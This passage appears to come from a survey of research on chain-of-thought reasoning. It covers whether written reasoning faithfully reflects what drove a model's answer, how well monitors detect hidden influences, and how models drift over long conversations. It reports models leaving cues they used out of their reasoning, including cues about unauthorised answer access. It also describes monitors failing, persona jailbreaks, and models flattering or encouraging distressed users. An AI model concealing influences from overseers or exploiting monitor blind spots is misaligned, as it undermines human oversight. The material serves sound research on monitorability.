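Written steps can still matter even when the phrase that asks for them brings only small gains. Measuring what the steps contribute requires an answer produced without them, which has become surprisingly hard to get. Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing had prevented the model from reasoning in the "direct" condition too.

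They therefore used two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer, without working. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left almost no room to reason. The request often failed. On GSM8K, 43% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and a third still did when the instruction forbade working "under any circumstances".

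Qwen4-Max is a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode switched off. Its gain from "Let's think step by step" differs greatly between the two baselines, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Test | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 8.0 | 16.2 |
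| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 |

The gap follows largely from how often the model reasons anyway. If w is the share of requested answers that run long, and long answers are about as accurate as those with an explicit chain of thought, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

On MATH-500, Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Telling this model to think step by step raised its score by two or three points, compared with about 16 points from letting it write anything at all.

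Whether a model writes out its reasoning can also affect what testers conclude about other prompts. Ariel and colleagues gave the 29 open-weight models five GSM8K questions with bare answers before the real question. On average, accuracy with these examples was 5.67 points lower than with requested answers but 2.87 points higher than with forced answers. The models had reasoned at length in 43.7% of requested answers without the examples, but did so in only 4.0% with them. The examples appear to have helped the models a little with the task while discouraging them from reasoning through it. A tester who saw only the drop in accuracy could easily conclude that the models were poor at learning from examples.

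The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between models. In about one pair of models in five, switching from requested to forced answers changed which model gained more. The better baseline depends on the purpose. A company that will tell its chatbot to reply briefly should test it with that instruction. Forced answers come closer to removing the reasoning, but writing the start of a model's reply for it can disturb the model in other ways, and one of the 29 models reacted unusually. Some of the 16 points may come from that disturbance.

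Users cannot switch off reasoning in the latest flagship models from three leading developers, as with Claude Fable 5. A tester who wants to measure how much reasoning helps can therefore only ask the model for a direct answer or write the start of the answer for it, and the measured benefit will depend on which method they use.

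## Whether written reasoning shows what shaped the answer

A chain of thought can improve an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Suppose a model picks option A in a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. Its second reply contains four paragraphs about the subject, which may be true and convincing but never mention the professor's view that changed the answer.

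Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the text seems, and from correctness, which is whether the answer is right. A model can guess the right answer and then describe a textbook method it never used, or it can accurately report a calculation that contains a mistake. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across several models and sets of questions.

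*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that are easy to confuse. A monitor here is a person or program, usually another language model, that checks what a model writes.

| Property | It holds when | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | An observer can read some form of the reasoning | The text is available |
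| Mechanistic faithfulness | The text reflects the computation behind the output | Activations encode what a step says, and this encoding helps cause the output |
| Behavioural monitorability | A particular monitor can detect a particular behaviour | The monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases |
| Mechanistic localisability | A small part of the network controls the behaviour | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |

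Some providers release only a summary of the reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may drop hesitations and changes of mind, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The full text may mention the professor even if the summary does not.

### The hint test

The standard for mechanistic faithfulness is demanding, so most experiments check a smaller part of it. The commonest is the hint test, in which researchers put an influence into the context themselves and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models as follows:

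1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as an expert's opinion or a supposed answer key.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the option that the cue names.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in these cases acknowledge the cue.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = (answers that moved to the cue, with the cue acknowledged) / (all answers that moved to the cue)

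The two runs use the same question x and weights θ, and only the context c differs. The test therefore directly measures whether a model's written reasoning mentions an influence from its context. It does not check the rest of the reasoning. It also does not measure how easily cues sway a model's answers, because the third step excludes cases where the cue has no effect.

The design of the test affects how much a switch to the suggested answer proves. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong cues, and only questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, so that an ordinary error is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the cue. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model choosing among four options will sometimes pick the suggested one by chance.

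Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before the first prominent reasoning models. According to Young, they added biasing features to few-shot prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or an opinion from an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this design can rule out the possibility that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If it did, a feature that didn't affect the reasoning couldn't change the answer.

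Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For more worrying cues, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

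The researchers then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning and so report more of what influenced it. The rate at which it reported these influences rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that cues pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the scenarios they mentioned using the cues in under 2% of cases.

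Young's newer measurements are much higher. The questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young scored the same chains of thought in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to three other models. Some of the results, in percent:

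| Model | Word search first | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

The two methods differ by 30 points for Qwen3.5-27B, although they scored identical text. A model can mention a cue without stating that it relied on the cue, and the word search counts that mention as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the difference. The higher score is therefore poor evidence that models have become more likely to acknowledge the cues they use.

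Comparing rates within one study is safer than comparing them across studies. In Young's study, when a cue changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 79.4% of the time if it came from unauthorised access, 53.9% if it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% if it was a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. Models seem least likely to acknowledge cues that resemble social pressure.

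The models also mentioned the cue far more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. In a rough keyword count, the rates were about 87.5% and 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B they were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a user who saw only its answers would never have learned of the cues.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use than giving a model a tip about an exam question. It used 5,100 samples and 15 open-weight models. The cue was a preference, which appeared either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool. All 15 models followed the preference without saying so more often when it came from the tool than when it came from the user. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they also did this more often when they had to infer the preference from other information. Agents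 take in much of their context through tools, so a test that puts the cue in the user's message may overstate how often an agent would report the cue's influence.

### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Researchers can also test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them, then checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer after half of its reasoning, it probably did not need the other half. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

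Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined this truncation test with probes. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where most questions require only recall, and on GPQA Diamond, where most require several steps. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

- They cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option at once.
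- They used a probe, a small trained classifier, to read the answer from the model's activations up to that point.
- They gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to say which answer the reasoning had settled on, if any.

A prediction counted as accurate if it matched the answer that the model later gave, right or wrong.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the model reading the text could not predict the answer until much later. On the science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from the activations and from the text at about the same rate.

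Boppana and colleagues quantified the contrast by plotting each method's accuracy against position in the chain of thought. They smoothed the curves, measured their slopes at every 5% of the chain's length, and averaged the difference between the probe's slope and the text reader's.

Suppose, for example, that the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% during the reasoning, and the text reader's rises from 45% to 99%. The gains are 0.12 and 0.54, which differ by 0.42. If the accuracies instead rise from 35% to 95% and from 33% to 94%, the gains differ by only 0.01.

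| Model | Recall questions (MMLU) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.417 means that the text gradually revealed something already present in the activations, not that 41.7% of the reasoning was for show. The score can also miss a constant gap between the two. If the probe stayed at 90% throughout and the text reader stayed at 50%, the slopes would match and the score would be zero, even though the text never revealed what the activations did. The score therefore has to be read together with the gap at the start. The contrast between the two sets of questions is far weaker for GPT-OSS-120B.

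Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if the question were open. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of more than 90% from the first step. The probability stayed that high from beginning to end in 215 of 522 replies to recall questions.

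People who know an answer may still check it, and the model could be doing the same. The experiments suggest that this checking rarely changes much on recall questions. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. But there were exceptions, such as a question about Python where the probe had reached 90% confidence in one option before the reasoning turned to a difference between two versions of the language. Both the text and the probe then switched to another option.

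Expressions of doubt also seem to carry information about the model's internal state. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking appeared in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. But Boppana and colleagues found no reliable pattern in their timing. Reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's output in some conditions and precede it in others.

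### What a monitor can and can't establish

Li and colleagues tested whether a monitor's success or failure is evidence about faithfulness. In one case study, DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers fed its analyses back through the model and trained probes on the activations to detect whether the text contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The activations would reflect what the analysis contained because the model was processing that text.

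The researchers therefore intervened while the model wrote a new analysis, holding its activations at their average value along the direction that the probe used to recognise that a vulnerability had been identified. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they used random directions. This links an internal representation of the stated step to the model's output, although the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.051).

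A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors could read the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters hidden in text would make a program reserve too little memory. This was impossible because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same null character. The jury accepted the explanation, but two human reviewers rejected it.

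The jury judged badly even though it had all the information it needed, so a monitor's failure is not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. Making models write longer explanations might not fix the problem.

The other case study used a cue that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. In one example, a question about a medieval pope's speech on Jerusalem included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the option about rebuilding trade routes, and DeepSeek-14B switched to that option. A monitor correctly separated the 11 answers that the cue had changed from 11 that it had not. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and only the changed answers were wrong. Labelling every wrong answer as changed would therefore have scored 22 out of 22 without using the reasoning.

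Li and colleagues then looked for the part of the network through which the cue acted. They copied activations from a run without the cue into a run with it, and calculated how much of the model's original preference came back:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to the expert's. R is 1 if the copied activations undo the cue completely and 0 if they have no effect. In seven tests, the researchers found no place where copying reliably helped the changed answers more than the unchanged ones. The effect may be spread across the network, or their methods may have been too limited to find it.

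In 73% of these cases the reasoning mentioned the expert. But mentioning the cue doesn't show that it affected the answer in the way the reasoning describes, and the researchers could not check this because the mechanism was unknown. They conclude that a university auditing an AI tutor could use such a monitor to flag answers swayed by false claims of authority, at least in similar cases. The university could not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answers.

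### What an omission proves

Barez and colleagues, in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), treat omissions as a reason not to use chains of thought as explanations. But about a quarter of the papers they surveyed presented chain-of-thought reasoning as a way to make models interpretable, as did 38% of those on medical AI.

Arcuschin and colleagues found further evidence for this view without planting cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), they asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. They seem to have been justifying a leaning towards yes or no that they never disclosed in the text.

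In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that an omission may show only that an explanation is incomplete. A few paragraphs cannot describe everything that happens in a network, so some influences will always be missing. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful. But when they sampled more replies to the same prompts, some mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts.

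That figure offers limited reassurance because a user normally reads only one reply. If each reply has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 replies is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The other two models stayed below 50%, and with less conspicuous cues, extra attempts hardly helped any of the three.

Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument is that reasoning can transmit the effect of a cue without naming it. They compared the chain of thought that a model wrote without the cue (the old reasoning) with the one it wrote when the cue was present (the new reasoning), then measured two effects on the probability of the suggested answer:

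- Direct effect: the change when they added the cue but kept the old reasoning.
- Indirect effect: the change when they left out the cue but substituted the new reasoning.

Suppose the suggested answer has a probability of 10% at first, 30% with the cue and the old reasoning, and 45% with the new reasoning and no cue. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35. When the cue was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a statistically significant indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions, even where the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

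This is good evidence that the written reasoning helps to cause the answer. But invented arguments for option C would also push a model towards C and produce an indirect effect, and a reader still couldn't learn from them that the professor's opinion mattered.

### Easy cues and hard questions

Another objection to the hint experiments is that the hints are too easy to use. A model can use "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint may reveal little about tasks in which it has to write out its reasoning. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests.

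Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with clues that were themselves puzzles. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), they gave each model mathematics problems that it had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, they found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working on the clue nor mentioned using it.

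However, the standard was lenient, because a model could pass by either showing the working or mentioning the clue. In METR's example, a model that claims to have seen the right multiplication in a dream would pass because it shows the steps, even though it gives a false source for them. When the standard required mentioning the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with complex clues. The researchers had also written a special prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them otherwise.

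In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 newer models. When given a simple cue, every model chose the suggested answer without mentioning the cue more often than it chose that answer when there was no cue. The increase ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With a cue that required arithmetic, the largest increase was 5 points. But the models seldom followed the harder cue at all, and Dhoot notes that they may have been unable to decode it or less inclined to use it.

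The reply also confuses the difficulty of the question with the difficulty of the cue, which Duzan and Stickland (2026) separate in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. A hard question evidently doesn't make a model mention an easy cue. They gave seven reasoning models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which the models answered correctly only 7% to 31% of the time and on which written reasoning helped substantially. The cue was easy, because the correct answer was in the same position in every demonstration. It changed between 10% and 34% of answers, depending on the model and how the cue was delivered. For six of the seven models, a monitor found signs of the pattern in only 5% of those cases. For the seventh, Grok 3 Mini, it found them in 75%.

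In another experiment, Duzan and Stickland kept the question easy but made the cue harder to work out. The models made everyday choices, such as which flight to book, after reading something irrelevant to the stated criteria. In the simple version, the prompt might mention in passing that an airline's parent company had withheld wages. In the harder version, the model had to connect the airline to the offence through a chain of companies mentioned in different parts of the prompt. The monitor detected the cue's influence in 12% of the changed choices in the simple version and 51% in the harder one. This supports the idea that models reveal more when an influence takes some working out, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases.

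Models sometimes mention easy influences too. In coding tasks where a remark criticised a particular software library, the monitor detected the remark's influence in 93% of the cases where the model switched libraries. Whether a model mentions an influence seems to depend on the task as well as on whether it needs to mention it.

The reply therefore holds best for influences that are hard to act on, regardless of how hard the question is. Much of what shapes a model's answers is easy to act on, such as a plain instruction in a system prompt or an opinion in a retrieved document. How easy an influence is to act on also depends on the model. In Duzan and Stickland's experiment, most of the models wrote out the connection when the chain had six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could follow shorter chains without writing anything and wrote out the connection only when the chain had 15.

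## Drift in long conversations and changes that persist

In most of the hint experiments, the influence was in one short prompt, and the researchers could remove it. In a conversation that has run for hours, the influences may be spread across many messages, about half of which the model wrote.

Drift is a gradual, unrequested change in a model's answers or conduct as its context grows. If c_t is the context after t messages, a tester can look for drift by putting the same question x to the model at several points and comparing

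p(y | x, c₀; θ), p(y | x, c₂₀; θ), p(y | x, c₁₀₀; θ)

The comparison can reveal a change, but not whether the change was a fault. A change is not drift if the user asked for it, for example by telling the model to be blunter, or if new evidence came up in the conversation. If someone asks whether a medicine is safe and mentions thirty messages later that she is pregnant, the answer ought to change.

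It is harder to classify a model that reads a good argument and then changes its answer. Suppose a model supports a ban on single-use plastics. The user pastes in a well-argued essay against such bans and asks for a summary, and the model later opposes the ban. The user never asked it to change sides, but the essay did give reasons. Some further facts would help to settle the matter:

- Whether the essay told the model anything new. If the model could already recite the arguments and still supported the ban, reading them again gave it little reason to switch.
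- Whether the reasons did the work. An essay of the same length and tone with the arguments cut out should not move a model that is weighing evidence.
- Whether repetition adds to the effect. Under Bayes' rule, five copies of one essay are worth no more than one.
- Whether an equally good essay on the other side brings the model back.
- Whether the change stays on topic. An essay about plastic bags should not alter answers about the death penalty.

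The model's own explanation of why it changed its answer would be easier to get, but it would be weak evidence because models often leave simple influences out of their written reasoning.

### Debating, reading and changing sides

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models a question, had each model carry out a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again. They recorded two kinds of answer. For the "stated belief", the model chose between two opposing statements. For the "behaviour", it made a decision in a practical scenario, sometimes by calling a software tool, and another model judged which of the two statements the decision fitted.

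In two of the four tasks, a second model tried to change the first model's position over ten rounds of conversation. In the debate task, each model argued for one side using any technique. In the persuasion task, one model had to use a particular technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that some models accept and others refuse. In one dilemma, street artists plan a loud political performance in a public square but lack two of the permits, and the city must decide whether to allow it.

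In the other two tasks, the models either read and summarised political works, up to 80,000 words at a time, or researched the same works on the web, without anyone trying to persuade them. The researchers then asked them 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, first for stated belief and then for behaviour. The persuasion figures are for the technique of presenting facts.

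| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
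| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The researchers picked questions on which models took opposite sides, and these are probably closer calls than most, so GPT-5's 54.7% does not mean that a debate would reverse half of all its opinions. A safety team might also welcome some of the changes. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the borderline requests, and that its refusals tended to convince the other model that the request was harmful.

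To see when the changes happened, the researchers varied the length of the persuasion task from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A tester who stopped once a model's stated beliefs had settled could therefore miss later changes in its behaviour.

Reading had a slower effect, at least when the material was conservative. The researchers gave four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works. Longer reading of the conservative works generally changed more answers, while the progressive works tended to change answers early or not at all. The models mostly gave progressive answers to begin with, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction. GPT-5, for example, initially took the conservative side on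 21.6% of the survey questions. Conservative reading raised that share by a net 7.2 percentage points, and progressive reading lowered it by 1.4.

Those net movements are much smaller than the 13.5% of answers that changed, so many of the changes must have cancelled each other out. Some of GPT-5's answers moved in the opposite direction to the text it had just read, which is hard to describe as persuasion.

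Geng and colleagues also tested whether the arguments were responsible. They took six of the works and ten survey topics, a selection on which Grok 4 changed its answers unusually often, and blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each topic. With the conservative works, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers both after reading the full text and after reading it with 200 sentences blanked out. They conclude that the broad framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic.

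Their reverse test makes this less clear. When Grok 4 read only the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative works, it also changed 90.0% of its answers. Either part of the text seems to have been enough on its own. A political book makes the same case in many ways, and a search for similar sentences will miss arguments that apply to a topic without naming it. The researchers acknowledge that their method mainly captures similarity of meaning.

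### What a forced choice can show

The prompts for stated beliefs told the model to choose A or B and not to hedge. Most users would never see an answer forced in this way. When one model was free to say what it would decide about the street artists, it allowed the performance with a volume limit, an early finish and volunteer marshals. The judge recorded this as support for the artists. A forced choice hides such middle positions, so a model that moves from just below the midpoint to just above it counts as having changed sides completely.

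The researchers therefore also asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and calculated

d = s × (rating after − rating before)

where s is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. A positive d means that the model moved away from its original side. Going from 45 to 55 gives 10, and going from 20 to 90 gives 70, though each would be one changed answer under a forced choice. GPT-5 averaged 29.2 points after debates. If all of that movement came from the 54.7% of cases in which its choice changed, it moved by about 53 points in those cases, which is far more than a wobble around the middle.

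Another difficulty is that some answers change by chance. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time, its answers to the same question asked twice will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, even if its context has no effect. The published rates include these chance changes, but they probably matter little for GPT-5's stated beliefs. The model changed only 1.7% of its survey answers after research, so random variation cannot explain much of the 13.5% it changed after reading. Even a model that was evenly split on every question would change only about half of its answers by chance, well short of the 72.7% that GPT-5 changed under persuasion.

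The figures for behaviour are less reliable. Grok 4 changed 23.3% of its decisions after reading and 24.7% after research, although reading changed its stated beliefs far more than research did. The similar rates may largely reflect random variation in the model's decisions or in the judge's interpretation of them. But constant random variation cannot explain why behaviour changed more as the persuasion went on, so that result is more reliable.

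What a decision reveals is also debatable. In one scenario, the model ran a border checkpoint and had to decide whether to admit a French business traveller whose documents were missing. It refused, and the judge took this as support for stricter immigration controls, but a border officer of any political persuasion might have done the same. Forced choices are useful for comparing contexts because the same crude measure applies to each, but they are poor evidence of how an ordinary reply would read.

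### A measure inside the network

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the activations. Developers train a chatbot to write as a helpful assistant, but the network can produce many other characters, and a long conversation might bring one out. The study used three open-weight models without reasoning: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, the researchers found the direction that separates the assistant from the other characters:

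1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as bard, ghost and consultant, and had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt.
2. They discarded replies that did not play the role and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave a vector for each role.
3. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the normal vector. The result is the Assistant Axis.

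They also used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the roles differed most, without labelling which replies came from the normal assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the normal assistant lay close to one end. The direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, which suggests that the axis is a major feature of how these models represent characters.

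Pushing the activations along the axis changed the models' behaviour. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

The researchers then measured where replies fell on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other AI models played the users, in 100 conversations for each type of subject. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away from it. The messages that moved them included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice.

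But this movement may not be drift in the strict sense. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The model's position seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and conversations seem to move away from the assistant end because the user's messages do. A tester could check this by pasting a late message into a fresh conversation. If the reply falls in the same place, the earlier turns had little direct effect, although they may have led the user to write that message.

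One of their case studies fits this reading. A user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its replies moved away from the assistant end and included unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the replies moved back. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, even though the instruction to play the broker was still in its context.

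The researchers also tested whether distance from the assistant end was linked to harm. They had models take on a role and answer one harmless question, then asked a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The kind of character also mattered, as "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" although both were about equally far from the assistant.

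### Limiting the movement

If leaving the assistant's usual range makes harm more likely, preventing the departure might reduce it. Lu and colleagues tried this with "activation capping", which changes the activations h at a chosen layer as follows:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The method therefore intervenes only when a model moves too far from the assistant end. The researchers applied it at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

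With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined results on four tests, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly.

The 60% reduction was measured on 1,100 short prompts instructing the model to adopt a harmful persona, a form of jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safeguards). It does not measure drift over a long conversation. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% cut from a rate of 80% would still leave 32%. The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by trying many combinations on these same tests, which may overstate the benefit.

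For long conversations, the evidence is a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first but eventually called the user a pioneer. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen went back to hedging, and Llama responded to the distress by suggesting contact with other people. These replays kept the user's messages unchanged, but a real user might have answered the better replies differently.

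### Two models talking to each other

Conversations can drift even without a human participant. When two models talk, each one's output becomes the other's context, so small habits can build up. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's observation that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made largely of symbols. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many different starting points.

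Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. When each model debated a copy of itself, the different models' conversations began close together by this measure and then moved apart, each model towards its own region. The same pattern appeared without assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places.

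One of their statistics for this separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But with W_A and W_B for the two spreads and D for the distance between the centres,

score = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A

which is always above 1 if the other model's replies vary at all. Two identical sets of replies would score 2, and half of the eight published scores are below that. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are real.

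Ko and Geiping measured how much different models influence each other. They drew a line between where models A and B each end up when talking to themselves, then calculated how far along it A moved towards B's endpoint after the two talked to each other. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way on average, and Claude Haiku only 0.27. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners picked up the habit. The replies also moved a good deal off the line, so the result was more than a blend of the two models' styles.

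Opinions did not follow the same pattern. Some GPT models that started as opponents of a proposal became more supportive, while Grok kept a strong position throughout. When models discussed a topic without assigned sides, they settled at different levels of support and did not become steadily more extreme. Two agents can therefore come to sound alike while still disagreeing, so a monitor that tracks only style or only opinion would miss part of the change.

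### Safeguards in long exchanges

OpenAI has acknowledged a related problem in ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the product's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after many more messages. The weights don't change during a conversation, but the training has less effect on the answers as more text competes with it.

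OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so readers cannot tell how many unsafe responses remained.

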